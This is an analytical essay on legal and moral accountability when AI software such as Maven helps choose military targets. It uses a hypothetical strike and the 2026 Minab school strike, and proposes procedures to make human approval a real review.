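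Spadaro notes that command responsibility can still apply when superiors fail to prevent crimes by the software's operators and developers. The analysts, the officers who set the threshold and the technicians who maintain the data may all be somebody's subordinates. The general above the colonel can therefore be liable for failing to prevent a crime by one of them, but not merely because the software was wrong.

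### Military discipline

An army can punish carelessness that a war crimes court cannot. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal law, covers disobeying orders or regulations and dereliction of duty, which can include neglect. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) considers it a more realistic basis for action over the school strike than the Rome Statute. Prosecutors would have to prove that the colonel had a duty to examine the grounds for the strike, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it, but not that she knew about the family.

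Armies also have milder measures, such as reprimands and removal from command. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 staff and patients. The American general in charge told the Senate that the attack was a mistake (Hathaway and Khan, *“Mistakes” in War*, 2024). In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

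An army disciplines people for breaking its rules, so discipline does little about bad rules, which is a serious weakness when targets come from a computer-generated list. The colonel neglected her duty if a regulation required her to see the evidence. But if headquarters had told officers to accept the list, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender, she did what her army expected by approving the strike in 90 seconds. The people who gave that instruction would then decide whether to punish anyone for it.

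### The state and compensation

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it must compensate for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute leaves this responsibility of states unaffected. A claimant would have to show that the strike broke the law, but not which officer was at fault or what that officer was thinking.

State responsibility suits errors that many people share. The analyst did not open the phone records, the colonel did not ask for them, and headquarters did not pass on the test report. Each failure may be too small for a criminal conviction, but all three are attributable to the same state. If opening the records would have taken ten minutes and the strike on the house was not urgent, the state will struggle to show that it did everything feasible to verify the target.

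Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque military AI undermines victims' right to a remedy, because nobody can tell who the perpetrator was or how the decision to kill was made. This is a serious obstacle to a criminal case but less of an obstacle to a claim against a state, since the survivors usually know whose aircraft dropped the bomb.

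Claims against states face different main difficulties. States normally bring these claims against each other, survivors often have no court that will hear their case, and the attacker holds the evidence about precautions. A reasonable mistake also creates no duty to compensate, because it doesn't break the law. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposes strengthening state responsibility for autonomous weapons, so that states answer for serious violations even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In the case of the house, such a scheme could pay the family's relatives without a trial of the colonel, but it would not satisfy people who want somebody punished.

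### Developers and suppliers

Suppose an engineer at the supplier had noticed during testing that the software often mistook houses near bus stops for meeting places, and told nobody. The engineer would have known more about the cause of the deaths than anyone in the army, but would still be hard to prosecute. Crootof notes that programmers, designers and manufacturers can be directly liable only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to a crime. Under the Rome Statute, people who help with a crime are liable only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineer's purpose was to finish the product. The ICC could not try the company, because it can try only individuals, but some national courts can prosecute companies or hear civil claims against them.

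Scharf and Bazzy would instead use the part of Article 25 that covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and helped to organise the attack. They suggest treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convicting programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders who knowingly contributed to a system with a foreseeable risk of unlawful attacks.

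The comparison is weak on the most important point, the mental state that Article 25 requires. A person must either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga helped people who meant to attack civilians, but nobody in the colonel's headquarters meant to, and the software can't form an intention. Scharf and Bazzy at one point extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed safeguards, which is a lower standard than Article 25 sets.

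Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of fault, which others have proposed for these cases. It would require treaty changes at a time when states are reluctant to accept new limits on their armed forces, and reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them. Scharf and Bazzy also think that serious crimes should involve moral fault. Their best point is that if only people who understand a system's defects can be guilty, developers and officers have a reason not to learn about those defects.

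### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems, traces the term to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for autonomous machines. Matthias worried that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it seems unfair to blame its maker or user for the result. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it would be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for what such a weapon chose to do, and that punishing the weapon would make no sense.

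Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the same problem when a human relies on an algorithm, because there may be no human with the guilty mind the crime requires. The strike on the house is an example. The engineer knew about the bus stops but not about the strike. An officer at headquarters had read that one in five houses was wrong but did not know that the analysts had stopped opening the records. The analyst knew he hadn't opened them but thought the list was reliable. The colonel knew only what was in the brief. Together they knew enough to stop the strike, but a court cannot convict one of them by combining what all four knew.

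This gap in criminal liability is narrower than the one Sparrow described. A person chose to attack this house and could have refused. The army can discipline her, and the state may owe compensation. So someone is usually responsible for a strike from a computer-generated list, although it may well be true that nobody is guilty of a war crime.

### Heller's comparison with human error

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the problem of the accountability gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Human soldiers therefore already leave gaps, and Heller thinks the gaps left by autonomous weapons count against them only if they are larger. He expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets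 than people do, which would make the gap smaller.

Heller is right about the law, and the same point applies to target lists. If an informant had told the colonel that the house was a command post and she had believed it, she would be just as innocent of a war crime. One difference is that an informant may have lied, in which case someone in the chain knew the truth and could be held responsible. Software can produce the same false report without anyone knowing it is false. This difference does not exist if the informant was honestly mistaken.

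Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the comparison between human and machine error doesn't work. (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems.) Armies mostly use AI together with people, each influences the other, and an error often has causes on both sides. The bombed house supports this point, since the software misread the phones, a person decided to use phones as evidence, and two others chose not to look at the records. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those of machines.

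Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. Hathaway and Khan describe how it arises without any AI. The person who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander to give a low figure, the commander trusts the estimate, and everyone can blame a mistake on the intelligence. They propose that recklessness be a basis for legal responsibility. Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on failures to supervise and on risks that people should have foreseen, and wants the law to take account of errors by the whole system. That would cover the colonel who had read the test report. It is less clear how it would cover someone who never saw a risk, unless courts accepted negligence as enough for a war crime, which would be a much larger change.

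Heller's test also depends on what "larger" means. Suppose an army with human-made lists carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 per cent hit the wrong target. With software it carries out 1,000, and only 5 per cent are wrong. The error rate has halved, but wrong strikes have risen from 10 to 50 a month, and if every error was an honest mistake, nobody can be prosecuted for any of them. Heller's argument is convincing if the software replaces human judgement in the same strikes, but much weaker if the software mainly makes more strikes possible.

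### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Bo draws on Elish's work on aviation, where automated systems increasingly controlled the aircraft but the pilot remained responsible, and the nearest human was blamed when a supposedly foolproof system failed.

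The colonel could easily end up in this position. Her name is on the approval, but no one person's name is on the threshold, the unread test report or the daily demand for targets. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) argues that the final operator carries the entire burden, even for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. This exaggerates criminal liability, since an operator who could not foresee the deaths is the one most likely to be acquitted. The claim is more accurate for discipline, careers and public blame, none of which require proof of a guilty mind.

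The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can both result from the same strike. A prosecutor may find nobody to charge, while the army dismisses the colonel who approved the strike, announces that it has dealt with the matter, and leaves the system unchanged. Spreading tasks among many people can also make the next error more likely. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) calls the diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in itself, because people who will not have to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent it.

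### Whether a poor review makes the commander less to blame

The colonel's responsibility depends on whether she could have done something else and how much she knew about the gaps in her information. Her critics would say that she ordered six people killed without finding out who they were. Her lawyer would say that nobody can blame her for missing what she couldn't see, because she had 90 seconds, no phone records and a brief that sounded certain.

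If the colonel could have opened the records with one click and had time to do so, her poor review makes her more to blame. A doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's chart can't be excused for not knowing about an allergy, because the doctor was at fault for not checking. The colonel is at fault in the same way, and would be even if the house had turned out to be a command post.

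If the approving officer knew she had no access to the records, she can't be blamed for failing to read them, but she can be blamed for signing. She could have refused, or at least asked what the label was based on. She is less to blame if refusing would have ended her career, or if another officer would have signed five minutes later. She is still partly to blame, because an officer with the power to order a strike has accepted a duty to turn down any that nobody has justified.

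The commander who approved the strike is least to blame if the brief contained a false statement that an analyst had checked the records. Commanders have to rely on their staff, and she had no particular reason to doubt the statement. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever wrote it. But if she had seen the same sentence on 30 briefs that week, all from one analyst working alone, she had good reason to wonder whether it was true.

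One person's blame does not reduce another's. A general who demanded 1,000 strikes a day and closed the records to commanders may be more to blame than the colonel who approved the strike, but the colonel is still fully responsible for her own part. The general's role does affect whom an army should punish first, because if it dismisses the colonel, her replacement will still have only 90 seconds to review each strike.

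Criminal law does not match this moral view well. The less the colonel looked at, the less she knew, and the harder it is to prove that she had the knowledge Article 30 requires. A colleague who opened the records, noticed the bus stop and approved the strike despite doubts would be easier to convict than a colonel who never opened a file.

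## The Minab school strike and the problem of reconstructing a decision

An American strike on a school in Iran raises many of the same questions as the invented case of the colonel and the house by the bus stop. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives other tolls from Iranian state media (168 children and 14 teachers) and Amnesty International (156 people, 120 of them children).

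Some of the evidence is public. Satellite images show how the site changed over the years. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, has compiled the names and ages of victims from open sources. Munitions experts thought photographs of the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have those missiles. But almost everything outsiders know about how the school got onto an American target list comes from officials and other insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously.

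### From naval base to target

The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images that anyone can buy and found that a fence had cut the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, and three public entrances opened. The Los Angeles Times reports that the new walls and entrances were finished in 2017, and describes one such image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

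The next details come from leaks. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database, which kept the old label. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still marked the building as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, which ran the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

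The first leaks were less consistent than later accounts, which mostly agree that the school site itself was on the list. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but couldn't say whether the military had missed the depot or mistaken the school for it.

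In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Minab site was entered with its old classification into Maven, the software that combines intelligence for commanders, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

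CNN's sources said that senior commanders had set aside alerts to re-verify old records in the Pentagon's target-development platform in order to save time (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached many of the fixed sites.

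Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. These specialists map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the review didn't happen partly because of these cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

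The missiles arrived as parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home. According to Outlook India, the children gathered around their teachers after the first missile, and the second killed many more. Just Security describes three strikes, the last of which probably landed nearby.

### What the officials blame on Maven

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. In particular, some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

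Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that neither the quality of the data nor the job of spotting gaps in the intelligence was its responsibility. The company added that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract's terms.

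Palantir and the officials could both be right. Maven may have met the contract's requirements while staff waited for a warning it was never designed to give. This would be an error of omission, because staff would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that a person or a system had checked.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. Software can evidently do some of this checking, but the addition does not show that Palantir had ever promised to provide it.

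In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that it probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Later accounts put more emphasis on Maven, but they don't really contradict this, because a person had labeled the building as military and people failed to check the label. Both sides also have an interest in shifting the blame, since officers may prefer to blame a contractor's product and the contractor would rather blame the military's data.

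The leaks are harder to reconcile on whether there were warnings. In one account, staff expected a warning from Maven that did not come, while in the other, warnings appeared and senior commanders bypassed them. The alerts may have been in the databases but not carried over into Maven, or different people may have seen different screens. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* cites CNN's sources as saying that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list needed rechecking. Those messages could have been a general warning about hundreds of old records or a specific one about this building. A commander who ignored a specific warning took a known risk with that building, whereas one who received no warning may only have been careless.

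### Where a review would have caught the error

The most direct opportunity to catch the error came when officers prepared the target. The New York Times explains that when data from the Defense Intelligence Agency are old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify them with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures. An officer who did this for Minab would have seen the painted walls and the football pitch. The pitch alone would not have proved much, since sailors play football too. But a wall between the building and the base, with separate public entrances, should have been enough to take the site off the list until someone identified it.

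If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, the school might never have become a candidate target. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not made Iran's navy a priority, concentrating instead on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. The New York Times compares this with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after which CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

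It is less certain that the civilian-harm staff would have noticed the mistake. Mapping the civilian surroundings of the base ought to turn up a school next door, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether the staff's checks would have raised questions about the site. A specialist who accepted the building's label might have counted the houses nearby and still treated the school as part of the target. The staff cuts removed a chance to catch the mistake, but how good a chance depends on what information the specialists would have had.

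A lawyer or the approving commander could have asked when anyone had last looked at the building. A truthful answer would probably have stopped or at least delayed the approval. The launch crew had the least chance to notice anything, because ships fire Tomahawks from too far away for the crew to see children in the yard, as a pilot overhead might.

These checks required a recent photograph and a few minutes of someone's attention, but no knowledge of how Maven ranked targets. The only thing staff needed to know about the software was that it would not warn them about old data. The Minab case therefore supports the modest version of Moyes's argument, in which commanders need the evidence for each entry and some knowledge of the system's limits.

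The Minab strike is much weaker evidence about systems that score people, such as Lavender, because the mistake was a wrong label that people had written and others could have corrected by looking.

The pace of the campaign is a poor excuse for missing this error. If comparing a record with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, 17 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift. Real checks may take longer, and Central Command may have had many more candidates than it struck. But the Minab building was a fixed target, and the wall had been visible for about nine years. If Maven did reduce hours of list preparation to minutes, commanders could have used the staff time it freed for checks, but they apparently used the speed to produce more targets sooner.

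### An inquiry that outsiders have not read

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told the Los Angeles Times. By 11 March, reporters knew the main preliminary finding. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military then opened a formal investigation that would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

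The Pentagon says it assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. In April, the general submitted a report to Central Command, whose chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had ordered the investigation and was also in charge of the campaign. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command was still holding the report in July. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers.

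Cohen's sources also told CNN that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment that the military normally carries out after a strike. The first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. The sources called this omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

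The sources, all anonymous officials, suspected a political motive. In 2025 the same kind of assessment had undermined President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. But the agency itself may have contributed to the Minab error, which is a fair reason to want somebody else to investigate. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. That restriction is harder to justify, because commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from the interviews.

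Officials later told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released a report.

### Who has answered for it

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. On 7 March Trump blamed Iran, and two days later he said he did not know enough about the strike. In June he said that "mistakes are made". In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened, and suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments might be AI fakes. On 10 November, CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* reported that the United States had still not directly accepted responsibility.

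Within two weeks of the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the US military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody had deliberately targeted a school. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers Minab and a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people.

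The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the school as a target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The satellite images support the first claim well. The second concerns what somebody knew or chose to ignore, which is difficult to test without records of who saw which warning. The mission's standard of reasonable grounds is also much lower than the proof a criminal court would need, and its 18-page report is not binding. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report to the Los Angeles Times, though Outlook India reports that Washington denies the claims.

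Democratic senators asked Hegseth in April whether the military had used AI in developing the target and whether it would share the final report. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told Cooper that the military had in the past quickly acknowledged mistakes like this one, even when it needed more time to work out how to prevent them. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

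The only attempt so far to hold a named person responsible has been political. In November 2026 the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. In the fourth, Massie blames the school strike on Hegseth's removal of safeguards for civilians, including cuts to civilian-harm staff and the firing of the military's top lawyers. The House blocked the resolution by 211 votes to 204, but it could return in January 2027, when Democrats take control (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*).

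The leaks only partly support the causal link that Massie's charge needs. They show that the specialists did not review the site, partly because of the cuts, but not that a review would have found the school. The cuts also cannot explain why officers failed to check old data against newer images, which was the job of intelligence staff.

None of these reports names the officer who approved the strike or mentions anyone being disciplined for it. The public can connect Cooper, Hegseth and Trump with the campaign, but not with the decision to put this building on the list. So far, no individual has become the "moral crumple zone" for the school strike, meaning the person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the victims' families have no explanation.

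### What an inquiry would need

Outsiders have learned far more about the deaths at Minab than about the decision that caused them. Airwars found the names of two 13-year-olds, Zahra Jalali and Zeinab Bahrami, without the Pentagon's help. An investigator would need records that only the military and its suppliers have to find out who looked at the target before the strike and what they saw.

| Question | Record that would answer it | What is public about Minab |
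| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the database describe the building, and when did anyone last check? | The entry, with all its earlier versions and dates | Leaks about an old military label |
| Why did the 2019 note go no further? | Logs of the separate system and of who read the note | Leaks that it never reached the main database |
| Why did the site make the first day's list? | Maven's inputs, settings, version and output | Leaks that it was among the recommended targets |
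| Who received a warning about old data? | A log of alerts, with names, times and responses | Leaks that senior commanders bypassed warnings |
| What did each reviewer examine? | A log of the files and images opened, and for how long | Nothing |
| Who approved the strike, and on what authority? | The approval itself and the orders that delegated the power | No name |
| How much time did staff have? | Orders setting the deadline and the number of targets | Leaks about pressure for a large opening attack |

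Interviews can fill some gaps, but they can't replace the logs. An officer who handled dozens of targets in a day may not remember a particular one, and because so many children died, everyone involved has a reason to remember their own work as careful.

The software is harder to preserve than a paper file. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, so an investigator who entered the old Minab record today might get a warning that nobody got in February. Only a saved copy of the version in use at the time, with the data it had then, would show what the staff saw. The investigator would also have to separate Maven's contribution from those of the programs that work with it. The New York Times reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. If both programs handled the Minab record,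 a note that the target "came from Maven" would not show what each had contributed.

Palantir's staff could also be witnesses. The Los Angeles Times reports that several former senior officers now work for the company, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They may know what users believed Maven would check and whether anyone corrected those beliefs.

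An inquiry's findings depend on its instructions as well as its records. On 1 March, the day after the school strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an official cited in AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, the Army's investigation was meant to establish the facts, not to look for wrongdoing, and it did not recommend discipline. Looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. If the Minab inquiry has the same limits, it could explain every step that led to the strike and still leave open whether anyone should be punished.

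The Kuwait report also shows that releasing a document may settle little. The families received nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, which conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements in the same report. Readers could notice the conflict only because the Army had included the statements. They could not check a summary of the Minab findings in this way if it left out the evidence.

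### Earlier strikes and the missing record of AI use

Sometimes the public doesn't know that software played a part in a strike. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, three farm labourers were driving home nearby. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's system, detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

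The military had rejected Barakat's claim by then, and it never released the results of a second review, which it opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. For almost seven years, outsiders could not ask whether the commander had any reason to attack the vehicle other than that the software had found it. Anyone who investigates the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, whom an American strike killed in Iraq in 2024, faces the same difficulty. They have to establish whether software helped to choose the target before they can ask whether an officer trusted the software too much.

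In a study that Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi tries to make up for the missing records by looking at a whole campaign. The United States still classifies how many of its strikes Maven's algorithms aided. But Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, to December 2017, so Shabibi could examine civilian harm in relation to Maven's introduction. Shabibi reports that harm increased and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

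This is useful evidence against any assurance that targeting software has already been shown to protect civilians, but weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The date Maven arrived does not show which strikes used it, and harm can also rise because an army attacks more often, loosens its rules or fights in more crowded places. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, so the results may not apply elsewhere. If the military disclosed which strikes the software had aided, researchers could compare them with unaided strikes from the same place and months.

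## Rules and procedures meant to make approval a real review

Armies can change the approval process so that whoever signs has something to examine and a real chance to refuse. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, has published an article with five draft procedures for this. In the article's hypothetical case, a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a target at 2.47 in the morning. An ally's software has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, analysts the commander has never met prepared the intelligence, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander has no standard procedure and makes one up over the radio. The drafts are ideas for units to try, and the article gives no evidence yet that they catch mistakes.

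### Showing the evidence and its date

Software could show the evidence beside each recommendation, with the date and source of every item. For the school at Minab, it would have shown the last satellite image anyone had checked, the year it was taken, and the agency that had classified the building.

Showing approvers why a target was listed takes analysts' time, and it can expose informants if too many people see the file. Some software produces no readable reason to show. The best evidence in favour is the Israeli experiment *Black Box Warfare*, in which explanations made military personnel evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

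Showing the date of a record may not be enough, since senior American commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old records before the Minab strike. A stricter rule would block any building from the list until someone had compared it with a recent image, unless a named officer overrode the block. The override would leave a record of the decision and who made it, which an ignored alert may not. A fixed age limit would be crude, because a bridge can remain in use for decades while a house can change hands overnight.

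In one of The Cove's drafts, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and a flag for doubtful data. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before approving. This exchange makes a flag harder to overlook, but none of the four items is evidence about the target, and a commander can repeat a confidence score of "0.94" without knowing what it measures.

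### Limiting the number of nominations

An army can limit the number of targets its software passes on each day to the number its staff can examine. Fifty reviewers on ten-hour shifts, for example, can spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With 5,000 targets, the same fifty reviewers would have six minutes for each, and the army would need 250 reviewers to spend half an hour on each.

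The limit also delays strikes on real targets. A day's delay usually matters little for a fixed building that staff chose months ago, but a mobile rocket launcher may fire before anyone reviews its file. An army could keep some reviewers free for urgent cases and apply the limit strictly to everything else. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, makes a similar distinction in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Blank says haste is easier to understand when soldiers are responding to an attack, and "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing".

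Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of these systems kept within "the cognitive capacities of users", but it gives no numerical limit. A headquarters that wanted more strikes could also raise the limit sixfold by declaring that five minutes is enough for a review. And scheduling enough time for reviews does not guarantee that officers will use it. The Israeli officer B. may have had more than 20 seconds for each name and used only 20.

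### Requiring a source the software has not used

A rule that requires a second source has to exclude evidence the software has already used, because a source that shares the software's mistakes can't correct them. The legal officer's script in The Cove begins with the question of whether the target can be identified as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Another draft requires a second officer to approve AI-recommended strikes that exceed a set level of expected harm or that rely on an ally's recommendation, but this adds no independent evidence if both officers read the same brief.

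The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process after Minab. This makes sense for buildings, because a school may appear on a public map or website long before anyone corrects a military database. It helps much less with people, because public records rarely show who belongs to an armed group.

The rule also becomes harder to follow in practice as the software improves. Maven has more than 150 data inputs according to the Los Angeles Times, and more than 179 according to GZERO Media. Each new feed may improve the recommendations, but it also removes a source that a reviewer could have used as an independent check. To follow the rule, an army may have to keep one good source out of the software and accept slightly worse recommendations in return for a better review.

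### Planting wrong targets

To measure passive approval, suppose planners plant 20 wrong targets in an exercise and reviewers catch 14. Reviewers missed 6, so the estimated miss rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent. With so few targets, luck has a large influence on the result. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

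Here p is the share missed, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent range. The formula gives a miss rate between 15 and 52 per cent. If a real list contained 100 wrong names, the best estimate is that these reviewers would approve about 30 of them, but the test can't rule out 15 or 50.

| Wrong targets planted | Missed | Estimated miss rate | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
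| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

Reviewers who catch all 20 planted targets could still have a long-run miss rate of almost one in six. A headquarters would need to pool results from many exercises to estimate its own reviewers' miss rate with much precision. The formula treats each planted target as an independent test, so the uncertainty is larger if the same tired analyst handled all six that were missed.

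Planners who test reviewers with planted false targets also have to count the valid targets reviewers reject, or a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything. Skilled people have to leave other work to build false files that resemble the software's real mistakes. The test belongs in exercises, since a target planted in a live headquarters could lead to a real strike. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than usual, so the measured miss rate is probably lower than the rate in real operations.

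Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test in radiology. They planted wrong suggestions among correct ones and measured how often experienced doctors followed the bad advice, which a count of approvals would not have shown. In a military test, a bad result would give a commander a reason to change the time limit, the training or the software.

### Recording the checks and the reasons

A useful log would record the recommendation, the software version, the evidence on screen, the files each reviewer opened, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the target. The Cove proposes reviewing every AI-recommended strike and recording the model, its confidence, and the checks staff made. Higher headquarters would collect these records to look for patterns. The log should also include rejected targets. Israel's Gospel system reportedly had none to train on because the military had not kept them.

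Writing reasons takes time, and officers who fear punishment may write as little as possible. Some will paste "target confirmed" into every log entry, although an auditor who finds the same two words on 200 files can infer that the reviews may have been cursory. The log is also secret, and an enemy would want to steal it.

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, records allowed a review to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. The Biden administration then built up the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, the Los Angeles Times reports. If nobody can trace how software came to nominate a target, investigators can learn less from the strike.

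In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have given Central Command a strong reason to finish its Minab inquiry quickly. But Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so switching it off would have come close to stopping the campaign. A narrower pause could cover only the type of target involved in the error, such as fixed buildings with old records, until staff had rechecked those targets.

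### Maven's new check

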